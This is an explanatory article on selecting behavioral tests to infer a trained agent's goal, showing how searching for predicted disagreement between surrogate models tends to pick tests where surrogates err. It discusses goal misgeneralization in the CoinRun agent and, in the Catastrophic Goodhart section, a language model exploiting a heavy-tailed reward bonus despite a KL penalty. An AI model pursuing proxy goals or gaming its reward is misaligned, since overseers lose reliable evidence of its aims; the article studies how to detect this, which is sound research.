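# How choosing tests by predicted disagreement between goals selects for surrogate error

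## What is a goal test, and why are its results predicted with surrogates?

A goal test is a situation that someone puts a trained agent in to find out, from its behavior, what it is trying to achieve. Such tests are needed because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. The designer chooses the reward, but the agent may end up pursuing something else that happened to bring in the same reward during training. A goal hypothesis is a possible answer to what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent whose goal is in question is called the agent under test.

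A test is useful if different goals would lead to different behavior on it. Finding such a test requires predicting that behavior, and for all but the simplest agents the predictions come from stand-ins, called surrogates, which are sometimes wrong.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In each level the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which brings a reward of 10. Nothing else is rewarded. Throughout training the coin lay by a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on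 to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but it pursues a goal other than the intended one.

"Get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behavior on every training level, so watching the agent on those levels cannot show which goal it has. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after an observation is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observation under that goal. If each observation is equally probable under both goals, the ratio of the goals' probabilities stays the same however many levels the observer watches.

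Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a true goal and a proxy goal, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. They also prove that ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, can leave an agent with the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare enough, because the reward lost on those levels is then smaller than the shortfall that imperfect training leaves anyway.

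Moving the coin makes a level distinguishing, but how much an observer learns depends on what they record. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That rate is little evidence of an interest in coins, because a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, as it often lies on the way. Particular levels gave clearer evidence, such as one where the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

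Moving the coin did not fully settle which goal the agent was pursuing. An agent that runs to the end of the level may be trying to go right, or it may be heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two in another test by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

### Choosing the test

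In CoinRun a person can guess which change to the level will be revealing. With more goals, or a richer environment, the choice calls for a procedure:

1. List the goal hypotheses g and give each a prior probability p(g).
2. For each candidate test x and each goal, predict the behavior y. Write p_g(y|x) for the predicted probability of y on test x if the agent has goal g.
3. Score each test by its predicted disagreement, that is, by how far the predictions under different goals differ.
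4. Run the test with the highest score and record what the agent does.
5. Update the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2 if too much doubt remains.

This is a case of Bayesian experimental design, a general method for choosing experiments that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review. The most common score in that field (there are others, and they can favor different tests) is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal that a test is predicted to bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. With p(y|x) for the average of the predictions over all goals, weighted by p(g), the definition is

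EIG(x) = H[p(g)] − Σ_y p(y|x) H[p(g|y,x)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the goal before the test, and the sum is the average uncertainty after it. An equivalent form is easier to calculate with:

EIG(x) = H[p(y|x)] − Σ_g p(g) H[p_g(y|x)]

The first term is the uncertainty about what the agent will do, and the sum is the part of it that would remain if the observer knew the goal. Subtracting the sum keeps a test from scoring well merely because its outcome is random.

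Suppose the two CoinRun goals are equally likely before the test, and the observer records only whether the agent touches the coin. The table gives invented predictions for three levels.

| Position of the coin | Touches it, if the goal is "get the coin" | Touches it, if the goal is "go right" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits |
| On a ledge along the usual route | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.12 bits |
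| Behind the agent's starting point | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |

In the bottom row, the overall probability of a touch is 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. Under either goal, the outcome is 90% predictable, which reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits to 0.47. If the agent touches the coin, the probability of "get the coin" rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues report results that show how weak a poorly chosen test can be. They also trained a second agent, using a coin reward that an algorithm had inferred from images, and it got the randomly placed coin in 71.70% of levels. If 71.70% and 59.13% are the predictions for "get the coin" and "go right", a random level yields about 0.013 bits. It would take at least 80 such levels to learn one full bit, and the level with the coin behind the agent gives about as much information as 40 of them.

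The formula uses only the prior and the predictions. The agent under test plays no part until step 4, after the test has been chosen. Rainforth and colleagues therefore warn that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches the process that actually generates the data.

### When planning supplied the predictions

The idea of choosing environments to reveal a goal predates the CoinRun experiment and grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two reasons why behavior may fail to reveal the reward. First, some reward functions are the same incentives in different units. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's behavior in any environment, so no test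 can detect the change and none needs to. Second, some reward functions would produce different behavior in other environments but not in the one being observed, as in CoinRun with the coin at the end. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and the right choice of environments can remove it.

They tested this in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could add walls. One square gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. Their program chose each maze to maximize the number of remaining reward functions it was guaranteed to rule out. After 25 mazes, the largest error in its reward estimate for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5.

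In this work, the researchers could calculate what a given reward would make the agent do in a given maze. An optimal policy satisfies a known set of linear inequalities, and a planning algorithm can find it exactly. Later studies also kept to small problems so that this calculation stayed feasible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used expected information gain to choose questions for a human designer rather than environments for an agent. This required predicting the behavior that each candidate reward would produce, which the researchers did by planning in a 10-by-10 grid. Planning took the most computation, so they computed policies once in advance for a limited pool of rewards and reused the results.

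In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) applied the score to whole courses of behavior. Their program samples reward functions according to their current probabilities and computes how a nearly optimal agent would act under each. It then simulates each agent and measures how much more probable the agent's behavior is under its own reward function than under the mixture of all the sampled ones. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a closely related formula that uses the values of actions, which this kind of inference usually computes anyway. Bajgar and colleagues used only grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 squares, and note that the basic calculation requires rapidly more computation as the number of states grows.

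*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) includes tasks where planning was feasible and tasks where it was not. The first were small mazes with three goal squares, and three well-chosen mazes were enough to locate all three squares. The second used simulated robots, where the program had no table of states and transitions to plan with, so it had to train a new policy for each combination of reward and environment it compared. The number of training runs grew with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine, even with only five candidate environments sampled per round.

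In the small-problem experiments of all these studies, the observed agent or person was a simulation that followed the same rule used to make the predictions. For example, if an agent with a certain reward was predicted to take the shortest path, with some randomness of a known kind, the simulated agent did so. The encouraging results are therefore little evidence of what happens when the predictions are wrong.

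### Surrogates and surrogate error

A CoinRun agent works from pictures of the screen, and its policy is a neural network that training has shaped imperfectly. Planning would be hard, and it would show how an optimal player behaves, not how this imperfect agent does. Langosco and colleagues mention a better definition of the behavior to expect under a goal, which is the distribution of behavior that results from training an agent on the corresponding reward, but they add that this is intractable to compute in practice. A tester can instead train one such agent, or a few, and use them to represent the rest.

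A surrogate is a stand-in agent or model that predicts how the agent under test would behave if it had a given goal. The most direct kind is the one just described, a policy trained on the hypothesized reward. For "go right", that means training a new agent with a reward for reaching the right-hand end, wherever the coin is. This can take a lot of computation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) report in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that training one agent took about 40 hours of GPU time in a maze game from the same family as CoinRun, before they simplified the game.

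A kind of surrogate that needs less computation is the learned emulator, a network that imitates the results of a slow calculation. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) built one to choose planning tasks that reveal how far ahead an agent looks and how much it remembers. The computation needed for exact planning in their tasks rises exponentially with the number of steps ahead. They trained a network on exactly solved examples to estimate the probabilities of the agent's characteristics directly from its observed behavior, and the network's ranking of the candidate environments closely agreed with that of the exact method. Their emulator replaces the Bayesian update rather than the simulation of the agent, but its errors affect the score for a test in the same way. Where the agent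 under test is a language model, the surrogate may be a language model instructed to pursue the goal.

Every kind of surrogate supplies a prediction, p_g(y|x), of how likely the agent under test would be to do y on test x if it had goal g. The actual probability is q_g(y|x). Surrogate error is the gap between p_g and q_g, and true disagreement is how much q_g differs between goals. Because q_g describes this particular agent with goal g, not the best possible pursuit of g, a surrogate that plays CoinRun flawlessly is a bad surrogate for a clumsy agent.

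Surrogate error has several sources. Too little training, or training on too narrow a range of levels, can leave a surrogate unable to pursue its assigned goal in a new situation, or pursuing a different one, as happened to the original CoinRun agent. A surrogate may also differ in ability from the agent under test. An agent that looks three steps ahead can act differently from one that looks one step ahead, even if both have the same reward, and Dubey and colleagues set out to detect this difference. Finally, several policies may serve a goal equally well in training but act differently in other situations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When the agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem.

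These errors are hard to detect where they matter most. A tester can compare a surrogate with the agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, but the two goals predict the same behavior there. Levels that could distinguish the goals tend to be off-distribution, meaning unlike the situations used to train or check the surrogate. Running a test reveals the error of at most one surrogate, the one for the agent's actual goal, because the tester can't observe what the agent would have done with a different goal. A search through thousands of candidate tests therefore ranks them by a score that mixes true disagreement with surrogate error. This makes the search prone to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated.

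## Why does a search for disagreement find surrogate errors?

The optimizer's curse can arise even when every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the effect, illustrates it with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst always picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate exceeds the option's true value by 0.85 on average, which is the expected disappointment. With ten such options, it is 1.54.

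The bias comes from picking the option with the highest estimate, because an option that wins has usually been helped by a positive error. Each estimate is unbiased on its own. If the analyst had chosen the second option before seeing the estimates, its estimate would have averaged 0.

A proof of a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019) gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, covers options of any value. Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let s be the selected option, which has the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

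V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than s. The last term is the error of one fixed option, so it averages zero. The average disappointment, V_s − μ_s, is therefore at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

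Three equal options are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. A mistake in the simulation understated the disappointment. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures, some of which are below.

| Separation between neighboring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
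|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figure for a separation of 1.0 was 0.22, less than half the correct value. The curse shrinks as the options move apart, but it becomes small only when the gaps between them are two or three times the typical error.

### From options to tests

In goal testing, the options are candidate tests and the value of a test is its true disagreement. Take two goals, A ("get the coin") and B ("go right"), and describe the agent's behavior by one number, such as how far to the right it is when the level ends, in screen widths. On a given test, the agent under test would end up at b_A if it had goal A and at b_B if it had goal B. The surrogates predict b_A + e_A and b_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are their errors. The predicted difference is then

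(b_A + e_A) − (b_B + e_B) = D + e

where D = b_A − b_B is the true difference and e = e_A − e_B is the net error. The search ranks tests by the size of this sum, |D + e|, while only |D| makes a test useful. A test can reach the top of the ranking through either part.

Unlike Smith and Winkler's estimates, disagreement scores are also biased before any selection, because disagreement is a magnitude. If both goals lead to the same behavior, the test is worthless and D = 0, but an error in either direction makes the predictions differ. The test's score is then |e|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, when e is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

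Useful tests get less of this boost, because errors that go against the true difference lower the score. With the same errors, a test with a true disagreement of 1.0 has an average score of 1.17, and one with a true disagreement of 2.0 has an average score of 2.02. Taking the magnitude therefore narrows the gap between good and bad tests. The worthless test and the test with a true disagreement of 1.0 differ by 1.0 in true disagreement but by only 0.37 in average score. Ben-Haim's proof still works for these scores, and its conclusion is stronger because its last term now averages zero or more.

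### One good test against a hundred bad ones

Suppose a tester has 101 candidate tests. One is a familiar level with a true disagreement of 1.0, on which the surrogates make almost no error. The other 100 are unfamiliar levels with a true disagreement of 0, on which the surrogates' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

The familiar test scores 1.0. The highest score among the 100 unfamiliar tests averages about 2.75. The score counts errors in both directions, so its maximum over 100 tests is, on average, almost the same as the largest of 200 draws. If only positive errors counted, the average would be about 2.51, half the expected range of 5.015 that *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists for 100 draws.

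The search picks the familiar test only if all 100 errors lie between −1 and 1. Each does with probability 0.68, so the chance that all of them do is less than one in a quadrillion. The tester will almost certainly run a test on which both goals lead to the same behavior. The problem also arises in smaller pools. The search picks an unfamiliar test 32% of the time when the pool contains one, 53% when it contains two, and 98% when it contains ten. With all 100 in the pool, the familiar test would need a true disagreement of about 2.7 to be picked half the time.

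The highest error keeps growing slowly as the pool grows. The normal distribution's tail falls off roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the level that about one draw in N exceeds is near √(2 ln N). This expression is also an upper limit on the average maximum, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the limit holds even if the draws depend on each other. The expression is too high as an approximation, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), who computed the exact averages in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it that way except for enormous samples.

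| Number of draws | Average maximum | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

These figures are for signed errors. For disagreement scores, N should be twice the number of tests.

A program can easily generate a million levels, but they won't be a million independent draws, because two levels that differ by one block will usually have nearly the same surrogate error. Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation between estimates reduces the expected disappointment, because the winner's luck then differs less from that of the rest. At the extreme, if all 100 unfamiliar tests have the same error, the search picks a worthless one 32% of the time, just as if there were only one unfamiliar test. The effect therefore depends on the number of different ways the surrogates can go wrong.

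### Why the worst errors attract the search

The search in the example chooses a poor test because error is larger on some tests than on others. Suppose error had the same spread on every test and the tester had no other reason to prefer one. The highest score would still overstate the true disagreement, but the test with that score would be the best choice because no other test would have more evidence in its favor. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction for decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*, where an optimizer may choose well but expect too much.

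When the errors are unequal, taking the largest estimate can also mean choosing a worse option. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 20, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so choosing the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that taking the largest estimate can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule, even when the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for options with fixed values.

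The levels that can distinguish the goals tend to be off-distribution, where the surrogates have had the least training. Surrogate error is therefore bound to vary across the levels that a search for goal tests considers, and high scores come from off-distribution levels whether true disagreement or surrogate error produces them.

Good average accuracy does little to stop a search from finding a surrogate's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, almost up to the maximum dose, and then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data from evenly spread doses. If the drop takes up the last 1% of the range, the line's root mean square error is only about 6% of the peak outcome. But because the fitted line keeps rising,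 a search for the best dose picks the maximum, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the peak and the true outcome is zero.

This error is systematic, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. Checking the choice with a second model doesn't remove it either, because a straight line fitted to a separate sample will be wrong in the same corner. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness in a more realistic setting, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated data in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and a standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also reviewed 53 management studies that evaluated decisions with such a model, and 25 of them defended the practice by citing the model's accuracy. A tester who validates surrogates on ordinary levels and then searches unusual ones would be relying on the same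 argument. Averaging several surrogates per goal removes only the part of the error that varies from one surrogate to another.

Engineers who use a learned model to search for new designs have long had this problem. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe how optimizers exploit the model's inaccuracies in regions without data and so produce designs with misleadingly high predicted performance. The best designs may well lie in those regions, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes, so forbidding the search from going there could rule them out.

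### Errors common to both goals

The net error in the score is a difference, e = e_A − e_B, and its variance depends on how the two surrogates' errors go together:

Var(e_A − e_B) = Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B)

This follows from squaring the difference between the errors, each measured from its mean, and averaging. If the surrogates tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same tests, the covariance is positive and reduces the spread of the net error. When each surrogate's error has a variance of 1, the net error has a standard deviation of 1.41 if the errors are uncorrelated, 1.00 (the figure in the 100-test example) if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.45 if it is 0.9. The highest of the 100 worthless scores would average 3.88 with uncorrelated errors and 1.23 with a correlation of 0.9.

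Suppose both surrogates run faster than the agent under test and end up half a screen too far to the right, whichever goal they pursue. The errors cancel in the difference between the two predictions, so that difference is exactly right, but both predictions are wrong. Whichever goal the agent has, it will stop half a screen short of the position predicted for that goal, and the tester will have to decide which goal the result supports.

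Two surrogates can fail in the same way without making equal errors. A new kind of obstacle in a level might stop both surrogates, while the agent under test would get over it and only then act differently depending on its goal. The surrogates end in the same place, so the predicted difference is zero, but the true difference is not. Their errors are therefore unequal and happen to hide the true difference. In this case, the search misses a good test rather than choosing a bad one.

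A tester can make the surrogates' errors more alike by training both on the same levels, with the same type of network and the same random seed. Some differences will remain because the goals require different abilities. A "get the coin" surrogate has to recognize the coin, so an unusual background might confuse it, while a "go right" surrogate can ignore the coin. Their predictions would then differ sharply on levels with that background, even if the agent under test could see the coin clearly. A search for disagreement tends to select these levels, where one surrogate fails and the other doesn't.

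### Rare but very large errors

With normal errors, the highest of many draws is only a few standard deviations from zero. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a high threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, produce far more extreme values. Surrogate errors could be heavy-tailed, at least over a wide range. A surrogate may be off by a few steps on most levels, but on a few it may get stuck at the start and be off by the length of the level.

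Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what selection then does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their subject is the training of language models on a learned reward, but one of their theorems concerns any score that is the sum of a true value and an error. In the notation for tests, it states that

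E(D | D + e ≥ t) → E(D) as t → ∞

If a tester accepts only tests whose predicted difference is above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold, the average true difference of the accepted tests ends up no higher than that of tests picked at random. The theorem requires the true difference D to have a finite mean and to be independent of the error e. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, and the tail of D must be sufficiently lighter than that of e. Under these conditions, an extreme predicted difference almost always comes from one extreme error and an ordinary true difference.

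Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. Suppose the tail of e falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, D and e are independent, and D has no upper limit. Then raising the threshold keeps finding better tests, and their average true value grows without limit, although their scores still overstate it.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated picking the highest-scoring of N candidates, with N up to 65,536, which is closer to what a test search does. Except with one error distribution, whose variance is infinite, the true value had twice the standard deviation of the error and so accounted for most of the variation in scores. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen candidate rose steadily with N. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it first rose and then, in five of six combinations, began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates. A larger search can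 therefore find a worse test than a smaller one. The maximum error also grows faster with N when errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it grows as (ln N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal errors and below 1 for heavy-tailed ones. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies this expression by 1.4 if θ is 2, and by 4 if θ is 0.5.

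Kwa and colleagues write that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice for reward models, and they give an example where light tails don't help without independence. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero when the true value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with a wider spread when it is inside. The error averages zero at every true value, but nearly all very high scores come from inside the range, so hard selection finds true values of at most 1.

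Surrogate errors could easily be largest on tests where there is little true disagreement, such as a level so strange that an agent with either goal would flounder. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a case with this pattern, where heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest when the true value is small. As the selection threshold rises, the true value of the selected items falls toward its minimum, so hard selection does worse than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and calls the case where further selection is merely useless the weak form.

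These limits require scores with no upper bound, and many disagreement scores have one. The expected information gain for two goals, for example, never exceeds 1 bit. For bounded scores, the theorems are only a guide to what happens below the bound.

The best-known result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns the penalty that developers usually subtract when they train a language model on a learned reward. The penalty is for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Developers hope it keeps the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction assigns a total probability of c/t to outcomes with a reward above t. These outcomes add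 about c to the average reward however large t is, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the heavy tail comes from the error alone, these models may have no more true value than the original. This result doesn't require the error and the true value to be independent.

The researchers showed the problem in a small language model whose reward included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Although the training program kept adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target, the model still produced text full of that word. The same could happen to a designer who trains a level generator to maximize predicted disagreement, with a KL penalty for departing from ordinary levels. If the generator almost always produced ordinary levels but occasionally produced one whose disagreement is greatly overestimated, it would incur only a small penalty and still have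 a high average score. Zhang and colleagues prove that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large departures, does limit how much heavy tails can inflate the reward.

Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models for language and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about reward models, but it is little evidence of how common heavy tails are for surrogates in a game.

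### When the effect is mild

The curse does little harm if errors are small everywhere the search can reach. In the 100-test example, the search changes abruptly from failure to success as the errors shrink relative to the familiar test's true disagreement of 1.0.

| Standard deviation of the error on unfamiliar tests | Average highest score among the 100 | Chance of picking a worthless test |
|---|---|---|
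| 1 | 2.75 | Nearly 100% |
| 1/2 | 1.37 | 99% |
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 24% |
| 1/4 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

Halving the errors barely helps, and halving them again almost solves the problem.

Larger errors are tolerable if true disagreement varies much more than error does. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true values are normal with standard deviation s and whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the same for all. The fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

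h² = s² / (s² + σ²)

and the expected overstatement is (1 − h²) × √(s² + σ²) × M, where M is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. Majka and El-Mhamdi arrive at the same fraction for high thresholds when true value and error are uncorrelated. They also show that correlation changes the fraction without stopping the true value from growing, provided that the true value has the larger variance. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse works along these lines, since it uses Bayes' rule to shrink high estimates toward a prior.

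Hu and Tang checked their formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, while a program kept the best-scoring of four versions. On 16 test questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting, and the formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06. Better measurement helped in a separate experiment, where final scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 questions, but by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. A tester can't count on the same improvement, because running a surrogate more often on the same level only measures the same wrong prediction more precisely.

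For 100 tests ranked by the size of the predicted difference, M is 2.75. If true differences have a standard deviation of 3 and errors a standard deviation of 1, the winning score averages 8.7, of which 7.8 comes from the true difference. If the standard deviations are swapped, the average is still 8.7, but only 0.9 of it comes from the true difference.

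## Does it matter how disagreement is measured?

So far, disagreement on a test has meant the distance between two predicted positions. Testers can also compare whole probability distributions in several ways. The choice of measure affects which surrogate errors get high scores and how much one bad prediction can distort a search.

### Squared differences and KL divergence

Statisticians faced this choice when they designed experiments to tell rival scientific models apart. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) reviews the scores they devised. The oldest, which Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965, is the squared difference between the models' predictions. For two goals, it ranks tests in the same order as the distance does, but it exaggerates large errors. If one surrogate gets stuck at the start of a long level and ends ten screen widths from the other, the test scores 100, while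 a test with a real difference of three screen widths scores 9.

The squared difference also ignores how variable the behavior is. A gap of one screen width is strong evidence if the agent's final position varies by a tenth of a screen between runs, and weak evidence if it varies by five screens. As *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) explains, the score implicitly assumes a constant variance, and Box and Hill turned to KL divergence to avoid this. Between the predictions for goals A and B, it is

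KL(p_A ‖ p_B) = Σ_y p_A(y|x) log₂ [p_A(y|x) / p_B(y|x)]

This is the average evidence, in bits, that one observation gives for A over B if the agent has goal A and the predictions are right. It depends on ratios of probabilities, which have no upper limit.

Suppose the agent reaches a fork, with the coin to the left and the end of the level to the right. The "get the coin" surrogate goes left with probability p, and the "go right" surrogate goes left with probability 1 − p. The table compares KL divergence with two scores that cannot exceed 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint, and for two equally likely goals it equals the expected information gain. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities.

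| Predictions for going left | KL divergence (bits) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

Each extra nine in the surrogates' probability of taking their preferred actions adds about 3.3 bits to the KL divergence, which is infinite if they never deviate. Overconfidence therefore inflates the KL divergence without limit, and it is hard to detect. A tester would need about 300 runs of the same test without a deviation to rule out, with 95% confidence, that an agent deviates once in 100 runs.

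All three scores nevertheless put the four rows in the same order. *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia, 2025) cites a theorem that explains why, for experiments on a finite list of hypotheses. One experiment is sufficient for a second if adding random noise to the first's result reproduces the second's. The theorem implies that the sufficient experiment scores at least as high on every score that averages a convex function of the updated probabilities. All three scores are of this kind, and flipping the result of the 0.99 test 9% of the time reproduces the 0.90 test. None of the scores can therefore rank the more confident pair of predictions lower, whether or not the confidence is justified.

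### One broken surrogate among several

KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence can rank tests differently when the surrogates' predictions are not mirror images. If one surrogate goes left half the time and the other with probability 0.0001, the KL divergence from the first to the second is 5.6 bits, more than twice that of the 0.90 test, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.31 bits, compared with 0.53 for the 0.90 test.

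Average pairwise KL divergence and expected information gain can also disagree when there are more than two goals. Suppose there are four equally likely goals and two candidate tests. On the first test, two surrogates go left with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.01. On the second, three surrogates go left with probability 0.0001, while the fourth wrongly goes left with probability 0.9999 because of the scenery. The KL divergence averaged over all pairs of goals is 3.2 bits for the first test and 5.0 for the second, so a search using this measure would pick the second. The expected information gain is 0.92 bits for the first and 0.81 for the second, so a search using expected information gain would pick the first.

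A result with two possible outcomes can't provide more than 1 bit, so neither pairwise average can be the amount of information it provides. Box and Hill's score is a pairwise sum of this kind. Olofsson and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the expected change in entropy, and they cite an objection from 1970 that an upper bound is a strange thing to maximize.

Expected information gain limits how much a single broken surrogate can add to a test's score. If all the other surrogates make the same prediction, the test can reveal only whether the agent has the broken surrogate's goal. With K equally likely goals, the expected gain is then at most h(1/K) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. This limit is 0.81 bits for four goals and 0.47 for ten. For two goals it is 1 bit, which equals the ceiling, so the limit gives no protection. Several surrogates that fail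 in different ways can also exceed the limit.

### Crowding near the ceiling

When surrogates are overconfident, many bad tests can score between 0.99 and 1 bit, so the score hardly separates them from the best tests and ranks them above a sound one at 0.92. *Optimizing Experimental Design for Comparing Models of Brain Function* (Daunizeau, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2011) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it limits the chance of choosing the wrong model. For two equally likely goals, that chance is at most (1 − divergence)/2, so a score of 0.99 implies an error rate below 1%. But if both goals actually lead to the same behavior, the error rate is 50%.

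The ceiling does make the score easier to overrule for a tester who also considers how familiar a situation is. Choosing a familiar test that scores 0.92 over an unfamiliar one that scores 0.99 gives up 0.07 bits of predicted information. By KL divergence, the same choice gives up 3.4 bits.

Scores reach their maximum sooner when the observer records long stretches of behavior. Suppose two surrogates differ only slightly at each step, one going left with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Over 100 independent steps, the total variation between their predictions is 0.96. Small, persistent errors can therefore make a test look nearly perfect. The problem is worse with deterministic surrogates, because the total variation between their predictions is 1 even if they end only a tenth of a screen apart.

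Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by taking into account how similar the outcomes are, using a similarity function, called a kernel, that the tester chooses. With a bell-shaped kernel one screen wide, two predictions made with certainty have an MMD of 0.10 if they are a tenth of a screen apart, and 1.41 if they are either three or ten screens apart. The score is therefore low for small errors and levels off for large ones, but an error of three screens still gets nearly the maximum.

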